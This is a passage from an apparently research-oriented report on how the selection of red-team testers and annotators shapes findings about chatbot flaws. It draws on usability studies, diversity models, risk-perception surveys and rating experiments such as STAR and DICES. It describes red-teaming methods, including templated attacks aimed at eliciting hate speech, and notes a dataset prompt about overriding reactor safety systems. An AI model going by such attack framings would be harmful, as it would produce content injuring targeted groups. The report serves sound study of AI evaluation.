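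This field also provides good evidence for choosing experts. Nielsen (1992), *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, reports that usability specialists were better than non-specialists at inspecting interfaces, and that specialists who also knew the kind of interface were better still. For a telephone banking system, Nielsen and Landauer report that an average non-specialist found 22% of the problems, a specialist 41%, and someone with both kinds of expertise 60%. That gap is less than threefold, whereas the Swahili example assumes a fifteenfold gap. If most gaps in red teaming are closer to the banking figures, selection matters less than the example implies. However, a language that a tester cannot read is probably a more serious obstacle than an unfamiliar phone menu.

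Even similar experts notice different things. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John), four evaluators analysed the same four videotaped sessions. Of the 93 problems they detected between them, only 20% were detected by all four, and 46% were detected by only one evaluator. Because everyone watched the same tapes, the differences can't have come from what the users tried. *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014) repeated the exercise with experienced professionals. The nine who watched moderated sessions each reported, on average, 33% of the group's combined problems.

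Hertzum and Jacobsen's review, *The evaluator effect*, covered eleven studies and found such disagreement among both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both severe and cosmetic problems. According to *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, a page by the usability research firm MeasuringU, Hertzum and Jacobsen found that agreement between evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, depending on the study.

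If evaluators with similar training produce such different lists, a good deal of the variation comes from chance and individual habit, so these results are not proof of selection bias. Two red-team panels would then report different flaws even if a developer had recruited them in the same way. In the worked example, if two panels each include two Swahili speakers, there is a 49% chance that one finds the Swahili flaw and the other misses it. Anyone who compares differently chosen panels therefore needs to know how much similarly chosen panels differ, and should attribute only the difference beyond that to selection.

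### Estimating what remains unfound

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then checking what share of a later catch is marked. In principle, this method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the number of flaws in a chatbot.

Suppose that two panels test the same chatbot separately. Panel A reports 40 flaws, Panel B reports 30, and 20 flaws appear on both lists. Panel B found half of the flaws on Panel A's list. If that list is a fair sample of all the flaws, Panel B found half of everything, and since it found 30, there are 60 in all. The general formula is

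N = (A's findings × B's findings) ÷ findings on both lists.

The two lists contain 50 different flaws, so the estimate implies that ten remain unfound. Nielsen and Landauer derived a nearly identical method for two evaluators from their own model. It estimates the total from the average length of the two lists (35) and the number of different flaws on them (50), which gives 61.

The estimate is too low when the developer recruits both panels in the same way. If another 40 flaws appeared only in Swahili and neither panel could find them, the two lists and their overlap would not change, so the estimate would still be 60 when the true total was 100. The overlap provides information only about flaws that at least one panel had some chance of finding.

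Blind spots do not have to be total for this to happen. Suppose that a chatbot has 50 security flaws and 50 Swahili flaws, and that a panel finds 70% of the flaws in its own field and 10% of the others. The average results would be:

| | Two security panels | One security panel and one Swahili panel |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws each panel finds | 40 | 40 |
| Flaws on both lists | 25 | 7 |
| Different flaws found | 55 | 73 |
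| Estimated total | 64 | 229 |
| True total | 100 | 100 |

With two security panels, the developer would believe it had found 86% of the flaws when it had found 55%. With differently chosen panels, it would find more flaws but greatly underestimate the share it had found, because the panels' strengths barely overlap. The developer could sensibly treat an estimate of the total number of flaws from similar panels as a rough minimum, and make separate estimates for different kinds of flaw where there are enough findings.

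Adding testers would make the estimate vary less, but would not make it correct. In the usability data, the standard deviation of the estimated total, as a percentage of the number of problems observed, was 21% with four people and 5% with ten. These figures measure variation among people drawn from the same studies, so they don't account for problems that such people never see. Nielsen and Landauer thought that their model slightly underestimated the total. Red teams would also have to decide when two reports describe the same flaw, which is harder for a chatbot's offensive replies than for a misplaced button.

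### Does diversity beat ability?

Advocates of varied teams often cite a stronger claim than any above. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, reported that a randomly selected team outperformed a team of the best individual performers. They attributed this to the best performers in a large pool becoming similar to one another. They defined diversity as differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explained that this does not necessarily mean differences of race, gender or age.

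*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how the theorem works. A problem has four possible answers, a, b, c and d, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. One solver, Ann, can improve a to b and c to d, but she can't improve b. Another, Ben, can only improve b to c. Ann does better on average. But if the group starts at a, any number of copies of Ann will stop at b, while Ann and Ben together will get from a to b, then to c, then to d, so adding Ben helps Ann more than adding another copy of her would.

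*Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, gives a counterexample to the original theorem, showing that it fails if two different answers can have the same value. Thompson considered the corrected version trivial because it depends on unlimited copies of each solver. Suppose there are six kinds of solver. Fifty drawn at random will very probably include all six kinds. The best fifty out of 10,000 random draws will very probably all be copies of the single best kind, and together they perform no better than one copy. The mixed group therefore does better, but real employers don't choose among identical candidates.

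Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, which doesn't depend on the theorem. Thompson reproduced its result, but found that teams with the greatest possible diversity, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than a typical random team. She concluded that randomness, not diversity, explained the random teams' success.

Her critics replied on both points. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called her mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant", though he saw considerable value in her discussion of randomisation. Singer, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, held that her argument fails and that this shows why a clearer way to measure diversity is needed.

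*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) supplied the most useful evidence. In its version of the simulation, solvers look for high points on a loop of 2,000 positions, each using three step lengths. Teams of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, against 92.53 for the nine best, and did better in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. Teams deliberately built to cover as many of the available step lengths as possible beat the random ones. This convincingly answers Thompson's objection to the simulation, because randomness can't explain why a deliberately chosen team did better, but it doesn't answer her complaint about the clones in the theorem.

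The heights in the original simulation are completely random, so a solver who does well on one loop has no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues argued that such a solver is lucky rather than expert. When they gave neighbouring positions similar heights, so that skill carried over from one loop to another, the team of best performers did slightly better than random teams. Random teams did better again when solvers had a wider range of step lengths. Reijula and Kuorikoski, in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that the models give no reliable evidence about when diversity beats ability.

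This literature gives a developer no reason to replace its best attackers with people picked at random. Skill in red teaming probably carries over from one chatbot to the next, and the best performers tended to win when skill carried over. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research in which ability mattered more than diversity for difficult technical problems, and diversity mattered more for estimating quantities. The simple formula is enough to justify adding a Swahili speaker, without Hong and Page's theorem, because red-team findings accumulate on a list and the panel doesn't have to agree on one best answer. To improve coverage, a developer should look for skilled people whose methods differ.

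Romaniega points out that the theorem also assumes that all the solvers rank the possible answers in the same way. This is reasonable for a chemistry problem, but much less so when people have to decide whether a joke is harmful.

### Judging harm

So far, a flaw has counted as found if one person found it. But when people judge outputs, developers often combine several opinions, and the rule for combining them can discard a correct warning.

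Suppose five annotators judge a Swahili reply that contains an ethnic insult, and only one of them speaks the language. She recognises the insult with probability 0.9. The others see a translation, and each flags the reply with probability 0.1. If the developer goes by majority vote, it will classify the reply as harmful only about 5% of the time. Adding six more non-speakers reduces this to less than 1%. Extra non-speakers can only help when a panel is searching for flaws, but when the panel votes on whether a reply is harmful, they can outvote the person who understands it.

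The developer could instead act whenever anyone objects. This would catch the insult 93% of the time but cause more false alarms. If each annotator mistakenly flags 5% of harmless replies, at least one of the five will object to 23% of them, whereas a majority would object to about 0.1%. Majority voting works well for removing careless mistakes when most annotators are competent and their mistakes are unrelated, but it works badly when most of them lack the same knowledge. A developer could avoid much of the problem by giving more weight to people who know the language, or by sending disputed replies to them.

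People can also disagree because they weigh the possible errors differently. Philosophers of science use the term inductive risk for the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. Heather Douglas argued that scientists have to consider how bad each kind of error would be, and that this takes value judgements. One of her examples was research on whether dioxins cause cancer, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Someone who worries more about missing a cancer than about needless regulation has a reason to count a borderline slide as a tumour.

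The reasoning has a simple mathematical form. If a reply is harmful with probability q, flagging it makes sense when q times the cost of missing a harm is greater than (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm. The threshold is therefore

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Suppose two annotators agree that a reply has a 30% chance of causing serious offence. One thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold is 10% and she flags the reply. The other thinks the two errors are equally bad, so his threshold is 50% and he does not flag it. Neither has misread the evidence, so more training in how to read it would not make them agree on whether to flag the reply.

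Selection can affect the verdict here if different panelists suffer from different errors. A member of the group that the reply insults will suffer from a miss, while a product manager will hear from customers about false alarms. Their thresholds may well differ, but this argument alone doesn't show that they do, or that people with the same job or nationality share a threshold. Showing either would take evidence, such as surveys of perceived risk and experiments in which different people rate identical outputs.

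A well-known reply to the argument from inductive risk is that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to someone else. Red teams could do some of this by recording a harm's likelihood and severity separately, instead of giving a single rating such as "high". The developer could then apply its own threshold openly. But a tester who has had several hundred exchanges with a chatbot will not write up all of them, and in choosing which to report, she is already weighing the risk of missing a warning against the time a report would take up.

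## Surveys of how profession and background affect perceived risk

On most questions that pollsters have asked both groups, AI researchers worry less about AI than the general public does, though they worry as much or more about a few dangers. The surveys covered researchers rather than red-team panelists, so they are an imperfect guide to the views of the chemists, lawyers and security specialists whom developers also invite onto panels.

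### AI experts and the American public

The most detailed comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults from a pool it had recruited mainly by random sampling of home addresses, and weighted their answers to match the population. It also surveyed 1,013 AI experts between August and October.

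Pew counted people as experts if they lived in the US, did work or research related to AI, and had published or presented at one of 21 conferences in 2023 or 2024. These included NeurIPS, a large academic meeting on machine learning, as well as business events and a conference on fairness and accountability. Pew identified 8,377 such experts, and 12% responded. Of those, 74% were men, 50% were Asian, 32% were white, 5% were Hispanic and 2% were Black. Two thirds worked at a college or university. Pew had no reliable figures for the makeup of the whole field, so it could not weight the responses, which represent only the experts who replied.

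In the public sample, 51% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. Among the public, 35% thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years, compared with 20% of the experts. The gap varied widely across the specific dangers Pew asked about. The table gives the percentage of each group who were extremely or very concerned about each one. Some figures add two rounded percentages, so they may be off by a point.

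| Danger | Public | AI experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 56 | 25 | 31 |
| Less connection between people | 57 | 37 | 20 |
| Impersonation | 78 | 65 | 13 |
| Misuse of personal information | 70 | 59 | 11 |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58 | 52 | 6 |
| Biased decisions | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Inaccurate information | 66 | 70 | −4 |

The two largest gaps between experts and the public concern job loss and human connection, risks that nobody can discover by attacking a chatbot. The groups hardly differ on bias and inaccuracy, which red teams routinely look for. The headline result that experts are much less worried than the public therefore probably exaggerates how differently the two groups would approach a red-teaming exercise. Experts were more pessimistic than the public on some subjects. For example, 61% of experts expected AI to harm elections, compared with 50% of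 the public.

Men and women differed more among the experts than among the public. Of the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the US, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the public sample. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the risk chapter of Pew's report, found that some of the largest gender differences among experts were on data misuse, bias and inaccurate information. Red teams can at least partly test for all three, so the share of women on an expert panel could plausibly affect how much attention these problems get.

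A developer who wants testers with the public's worries about AI will have to recruit outside the AI profession, because adding more women from within it would not be enough. If Pew's expert sample had contained equal numbers of men and women, about 50% would have expected AI to have a positive effect, compared with 17% of the public. Among the women experts, 24% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 46% of men in the public sample.

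Experts' trust in AI companies also varied by employer. McClain and colleagues report that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A tester who distrusts the developer may try harder to find flaws in its system, though Pew could not observe this.

### Comparisons outside the United States

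German researchers Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap by asking about much more specific possibilities. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. Participants each saw 15 statements drawn at random from a list of 71, which included "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". They rated how likely each one was to come true within ten years, how risky and useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

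On a scale from −100 to +100, experts rated risk at 19 on average and the public rated it at 35. Experts rated benefit at 15 on average and the public rated it at −5. These differences are statistically significant but modest compared with the disagreement within each group. Expert status accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's average risk ratings, based on a calculation from the published test result. This share is low partly because the sample contained so few experts.

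The experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did. When Brauner and colleagues used each person's risk and benefit ratings to predict their overall verdict, benefit counted about three times as much as risk for the experts and about twice as much for the public. Two people could therefore agree on how risky something was and still disagree about whether it was acceptable, like the two annotators with different thresholds in the discussion of inductive risk.

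Brauner and colleagues' expert sample has obvious weaknesses. They wrote to people in their own academic networks and to authors whose addresses they found online, and encouraged them to forward the invitation. Of the 119 experts, 77 came from Germany and 93 were men. The experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. The test of average ratings did not adjust for age or sex, so these differences may explain some of the gap between experts and the public.

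The public and the experts agreed fairly well on which developments were likely, with a correlation of 0.73 between their average ratings across the 71 statements (1 would be a perfect match in pattern). The public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control, while the experts thought it more likely that AI would prefer certain groups of people. An expert panel might therefore be more likely than a lay panel to expect discrimination.

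Evidence on nationality is mixed. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compares Germany with China, cites earlier research in which Germans were cautious about AI, while the Chinese public strongly supported it and generally saw more benefit than risk. Brauner and colleagues cite a survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries that found mostly worry in richer countries and more enthusiasm in developing ones. But they also cite a large cross-cultural study which concluded that individual differences shape views of AI more than culture does, so a tester's nationality may be a poor guide to how much AI worries her.

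### Disagreement among AI researchers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for differences among AI experts. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and received 111 responses.

Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. For the claim that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, the averages were 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71, in the same order. These differences suggest that a panel of safety researchers would rate signs of uncontrollable behaviour as more serious than a panel of engineers would.

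The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven people. Most of these researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, so they may not be typical of safety researchers elsewhere.

Field also asked how well participants knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. Sixty-three percent of participants had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Participants who were more worried tended to know slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

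### Older research on risk and background

Brauner and colleagues used the psychometric model, in which people rate many hazards on numerical scales. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and others developed it in the 1970s and 1980s. Studies using this model regularly find that people who consider a technology useful also tend to consider it safe. In the German data from Brauner and colleagues, the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.64 for the public and −0.30 for the experts. Testers who use AI every day and like it may therefore rate its flaws as less serious, although a correlation cannot show that liking AI causes the lower ratings.

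Whether experts or the public see more risk depends on the hazard. According to the research that Brauner and colleagues review, the public sees more risk in nanotechnology than experts do, but health experts see more risk in smoking and obesity than the public does. The two groups often largely agree about natural hazards such as hurricanes, especially in high-risk areas.

The most famous result about background is the white male effect. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, surveyed 1,275 white and 214 nonwhite Americans. White women saw much higher risks than white men did, while nonwhite men and women gave similar answers. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) note that white men differed from every other group across a set of 25 hazards.

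*Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) traces the effect mainly to about 30% of white men, who judged the risks to be extremely low. Science News' *Risky Business* reports that the white men with the lowest ratings also trusted experts more and resisted giving the public a say in government decisions about risk. Most white men did not share this outlook, so a developer can't tell whether a panel will underrate dangers just from knowing that its members are white men.

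Later research only partly confirmed the original findings. In a new national survey, Finucane and colleagues found that white men again differed from other people, but *Gender, race, and perceived risk* describes the distinction as "more complex than originally thought". Some researchers suggested that women and African Americans see more danger because they feel less politically powerful. Satterfield and colleagues found that such feelings played a part, but race and gender still predicted people's answers after the researchers controlled for those feelings.

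In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues proposed that people judge risks in ways that protect the standing of the group they identify with. On this theory, a man whose status depends on commerce and industry has a motive to dismiss claims that industry is dangerous. This fits the finding that the least worried white men tended to hold individualistic and anti-egalitarian views. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2012), pointed out that, on the same theory, such men can be expected to see high taxes on business as a serious danger to society. If the researchers had included more hazards of that kind in their list, white men might have appeared more worried than other people.

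Red-team forms could have the same problem. If a form has categories for hate speech and weapons but none for needless refusals, a tester who worries about overcautious AI may look unconcerned because she had nowhere to record her complaint.

Pew's figures suggest that the white male effect does not fully apply to AI. Women in the public sample were somewhat more concerned than men, as the older research would predict, but the racial pattern was reversed. Among white adults, 54% were more concerned than excited, compared with 47% of both Black and Hispanic adults and 28% of English-speaking Asian adults. Pew did not report white men separately, so this isn't a direct test. Still, a developer should not assume that nonwhite testers will be more alarmed by AI just because nonwhite Americans were more alarmed by pollution in the 1990s.

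### From worries to findings

None of these surveys asked people to find a flaw in an AI system. A Swahili speaker with no worries about AI would notice an ethnic insult in Swahili that a worried person who doesn't know the language would miss. The surveys are still worth taking seriously because concern may affect where people look and for how long. But nobody has measured whether worried people try harder, or whether trying harder uncovers more flaws.

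With little extra work, a developer could test whether panel members' survey answers predict what they find. It could give them Pew's survey questions before an exercise, then check whether the people most concerned about bias wrote more prompts about bias and found more biased replies. If they didn't, survey differences would be a poor reason for changing the panel.

### Knowledge or self-selection?

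The meaning of the differences also depends on their cause. Experts may be less worried about some dangers because they know more. Brauner and colleagues cite research on aviation in which experts understood the relative risks more accurately than novices. If AI is similar, the experts' lower severity ratings would be more accurate, and adding laypeople to a panel would produce more false alarms. Likewise, if safety researchers are more alarmed because they have studied dangers that engineers haven't, a panel of engineers would miss real dangers.

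The other possibility is that people choose a field because of views they already hold. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 machine-learning students are worried about a catastrophe, and that 10% of the worried students and 1% of the others go into safety research. Even if nobody ever changes their mind, the field will have 20 worried members and 8 unworried ones. A survey would then find that 71% of the safety researchers are worried, against 19% of the rest of the group. Similarly, people who are enthusiastic about AI could be more likely to go into other areas of AI research.

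One part of Field's survey bears on this question, although Field designed it to test whether experts react differently to different arguments for AI safety. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading a short text, which was randomly assigned from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Field nevertheless suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The experiment gives that interpretation little support, but it doesn't rule it out, because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and spending five minutes on an excerpt is very different from years of study.

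Other evidence on the effect of knowledge is mixed. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which people who were more familiar with AI trusted it more, and a study by Lee and colleagues (2024) in which people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier. In the nanotechnology research, differences in values mattered beyond any gap in knowledge. A study that followed students from before they chose a field until several years afterwards would be a much better test than any of these, because it would show who changed their mind.

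If self-selection explains most of the gap, agreement within a panel deserves less weight. Fifty safety researchers who all call a behaviour alarming would provide much less evidence than fifty people who started with different views, because worry helped bring the researchers into the field. The same applies to fifty enthusiasts who find nothing to worry about. This matters most for severity ratings and the choice of what to test, and much less for a flaw that anyone can reproduce. If a prompt reliably makes the chatbot reveal a customer's address, the leak is real whatever the tester's reasons for going into security research.

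## Experiments that vary who judges and who attacks

A survey can show that two groups worry about different things, but testing whether that difference affects their red teaming requires an experiment. In January 2024, Google DeepMind's *STAR* study varied both who attacked a chatbot and who judged the results.

### How the STAR experiment worked

The researchers recruited 313 U.S. residents. Of these, 225 attacked a chatbot and 286 judged the results, so many did both. They produced 8,360 English dialogues averaging about 16 turns.

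A program wrote the instructions for each attack by filling in a template with randomly chosen values. It told the attacker:

- which rule of the company's content policy to make the chatbot break;
- how aggressive to be (low, medium or high);
- what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up facts or seeking entertainment;
- which group of people to target, if the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes.

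Attackers chose only the topic of conversation. The target groups were defined by race, gender or a combination of the two, such as Black women.

Members of the targeted group (the in-group) wrote half of the attacks on it, and outsiders (the out-group) wrote the other half. The researchers expected members to know the insults and stereotypes used against them, and so to write attacks more like those of a real malicious user.

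The researchers normally sent each dialogue to annotators from the targeted group. To test whether this matching mattered, they also collected ratings from annotators outside that group. In this comparison, in-group annotators alone rated 59% of the dialogues, out-group annotators alone rated 24%, and both rated 17%.

### What in-group annotators flagged

The table shows how often annotators judged that the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two kinds of annotator did not really differ.

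| Rule | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both combined | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

In-group annotators were therefore more likely to see hate speech, while the small difference on stereotypes could easily be due to chance. A developer who replaced an out-group annotator with an in-group one could expect about nine more reported hate-speech violations per 100 dialogues.

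The two kinds of annotator probably disagreed more often than this suggests, because each flagged things the other did not. In-group annotators more often objected when the chatbot alluded to their group or repeated a "positive" stereotype. Out-group annotators seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and more likely to excuse a dialogue because the chatbot had refused a request or added a disclaimer. These observations come from the researchers' reading of a sample of explanations, so they are weaker evidence than the counts.

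The paper's text gives the combined rate at which out-group annotators judged a rule broken as 30%, but its table gives 39% and an appendix gives 38%. The 30% is almost certainly a mistake, because a combined rate should lie between its two component rates, and both are 41%. By the same reasoning, even 39% looks slightly too low. Using the 30% figure would make the gap 15 percentage points instead of about 6. The hate-speech result is safer to use, because the table and the appendix give nearly the same numbers for it.

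The results also warrant less confidence than the p-values suggest. A simple comparison of proportions treats every rating as independent, but the same people rated many dialogues, so a few unusually strict annotators could have affected the result. And the two kinds of annotator mostly judged different conversations.

### A third annotator who reads the reasons

*STAR* also describes a way to settle disagreements without a vote. Two annotators rate each dialogue on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explain their ratings in writing. If the ratings differ by two or more points, an arbitrator reads the dialogue and both explanations, then adds their own rating and explanation. The researchers keep all three ratings. They choose the arbitrator as they choose the annotators, by membership of the targeted group or by professional knowledge.

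Arbitration could help in cases like the earlier example, where annotators who knew no Swahili outvoted the one who recognised an insult. She could explain the word's meaning, and an arbitrator who found her explanation convincing could side with her no matter how many others had missed the insult.

In the explanations the researchers read, arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of just picking a side. Many disputes were about the wording of the rules, such as whether a fictional story can "promote" a stereotype or whether bull riding counts as a dangerous activity. A majority vote would not have revealed these problems with the wording, some of which a developer can fix by writing clearer rules. But the researchers did not test whether arbitration leads to different final decisions from a vote, or to better ones.

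The procedure also misses some disagreements. "Probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" are only one point apart, so two annotators can reach opposite verdicts without bringing in an arbitrator. No one arbitrates when both annotators overlook the same insult, either. Arbitration is therefore useful, but it can't replace choosing suitable annotators.

### How much does background explain?

*STAR* used only two annotators for most dialogues, too few to show how much people within a group differ. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected far more ratings per conversation. The researchers asked 123 Americans to each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They aimed for equal numbers of raters from four ethnic groups and three age groups. A second set contains 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people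 in the US and India.

In the smaller set, raters judged the conversation unsafe in 33% of ratings and safe in just over 60%, and were unsure in the rest. Of the ethnic groups, Latine raters agreed most among themselves on one measure, and white raters did on two others. This is a good reason not to treat any group as having a single view of safety.

Aroyo and colleagues designed their study to capture diverse opinions, but they still had to select their raters. They excluded 19 of the 123 from their analysis for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. This is a sensible way to remove careless workers, but it could also remove someone who sincerely found nothing wrong with any of the conversations.

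Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, did a similar experiment with AI-generated images. They recruited 637 raters, spread evenly across 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 images alongside the prompts that produced them. They reported differences as the probability that a person from one group gives a higher harm rating than a person from another, so 0.50 means no difference.

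| Comparison | "How harmful do you find this?" | "How harmful would others find this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Women above men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters above white raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z above Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

These differences are statistically significant but small. Given one rating from a woman and one from a man, guessing that the woman's was higher would be right only slightly more often than a coin toss. The gender and ethnic differences shrank when raters predicted other people's reactions. Asking red-team members "could this offend someone?" may therefore hide differences that "does this offend you?" would reveal.

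Agreement among all the raters was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was low partly because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose images that earlier raters had disagreed about. Agreement was higher within some narrower groups. Black raters from Generation Z agreed with one another 1.39 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, compared with 1.12 times for Black raters of all ages. A developer who recruits a Black annotator without considering age may therefore miss an important difference.

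However, developers can divide people only so finely. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) uses statistical models to relate safety ratings to ethnicity, gender, age and education. For some small combined groups, it estimates an effect close to zero, with an uncertainty range of about −3 to +3, so the data can't show whether people in those groups are much stricter than others, much more lenient or about the same.

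Gender, age and ethnicity may not be the most important traits. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) examines a dataset of toxicity ratings. The dataset's creators found the strongest statistical evidence of an effect on ratings for raters' religious leaning, age and sexuality.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed earlier experiments in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, which gives the best estimate of how much background matters. They found only eight safety datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and their countries, including the larger DICES set and the image ratings. For each dataset, they estimated how much raters differed in their general strictness and how much of that variation background could explain.

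On average, age, gender and ethnicity (where recorded) explained about 5% of the variation between raters. A rater's cultural zone, meaning a group of countries whose people gave similar answers in the World Values Survey, also explained about 5%. Adding cultural zone to a model that already included demographics improved its predictions in six of the eight datasets. Even with both, roughly 90% of the variation remained unexplained. Two randomly chosen people from the same group will often differ far more than the averages of two groups do.

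Matching could still be useful, because the calculation mainly measures how strict or lenient someone is across all the items. A Swahili speaker might be as strict as everyone else on average and still be the only person to recognise a particular insult. Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked for individual items that only one part of the world would consider unsafe. They divided countries into four quadrants by whether their values were more traditional or secular, and whether people put more weight on survival or self-expression.

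In most of the datasets, about 10% of items appeared unsafe to exactly one quadrant. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries considered it harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. A developer that used only the first eight would have recorded the comment as safe, with no sign of a dispute.

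The 10% figure is rough because the method can count an item on very few votes. If two out of three raters in a quadrant call an item unsafe, the method gives a probability of 0.69 that most people in that quadrant would agree. That is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the item can qualify. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 excludes such items and reduces the share of culturally sensitive items to about 3%. Either share would matter for a chatbot with millions of users.

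### Experts and laypeople

None of these experiments had experts and laypeople attack the same system under the same conditions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier human red-teaming exercises by the participants' expertise, and neither of the two it lists under crowdworkers also appears under expert red teamers or domain experts. *STAR* had medical professionals and fact-checkers judge some dialogues, but it did not report how laypeople would have rated them.

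The DICES data include safety judgements from both experts and laypeople. Google's in-house trust and safety experts labelled the 350 conversations that the American raters had judged. One expert gave each label, and a group of five others checked it. The expert label differed from the raters' majority verdict on 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the raters said safe in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%.

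This reverses the usual pattern in the surveys, but the surveys mainly covered people who research or build AI. These experts instead write the safety guidelines for raters and supervise the company's evaluations. They may notice more violations because they know the rules better, or the rules may prohibit things that most people don't mind.

Some of the gap also comes from the way the votes were counted. If 45 of the 104 remaining raters thought a conversation was unsafe, the majority verdict would still be "safe", and an expert who agreed with those 45 would be counted as disagreeing with the crowd. The 34% therefore doesn't measure how often an individual expert would disagree with an individual layperson.

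The comparison gives developers a good reason to have specialists check whether an output breaks company policy. It provides much less evidence about whether the policy covers everything that would upset users, because the experts helped write the standard they were applying.

### Are the ratings real opinions?

A more basic objection is that many harm ratings may not reflect settled opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of research showing that people often answer survey questions when they have no opinion or form one on the spot. If annotators do the same, a difference between two groups' ratings may partly reflect how the researchers worded the question.

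To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers picked three pairs of prompts that they judged to be asking for the same thing in different words. In 281 cases, the same annotator had rated both prompts in a pair. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these cases and were within 15 points of each other in 70.8%.

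The most striking example is a pair of requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. The first mentions overriding the boron controls and ignoring alarms, and the second mentions manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator rated the first 100 and the second 0. The average ratings were 80 and 65, so the wording seems to have influenced many annotators in the same direction.

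This evidence is suggestive but thin. Three pairs are very few, and the researchers acknowledge that people could dispute whether the prompts in each pair are equivalent. In another pair, one prompt asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps" without that reassurance. An annotator who rates the second as more harmful may be responding to this difference in wording. A follow-up survey had only 15 participants and two pairs of prompts, and only one pair produced a statistically significant shift.

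Inconsistent annotators also tended to see less harm. Annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the others. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, so the usual assumption that errors cancel out in a large enough group may be wrong. However, part of this pattern could have a simpler explanation, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

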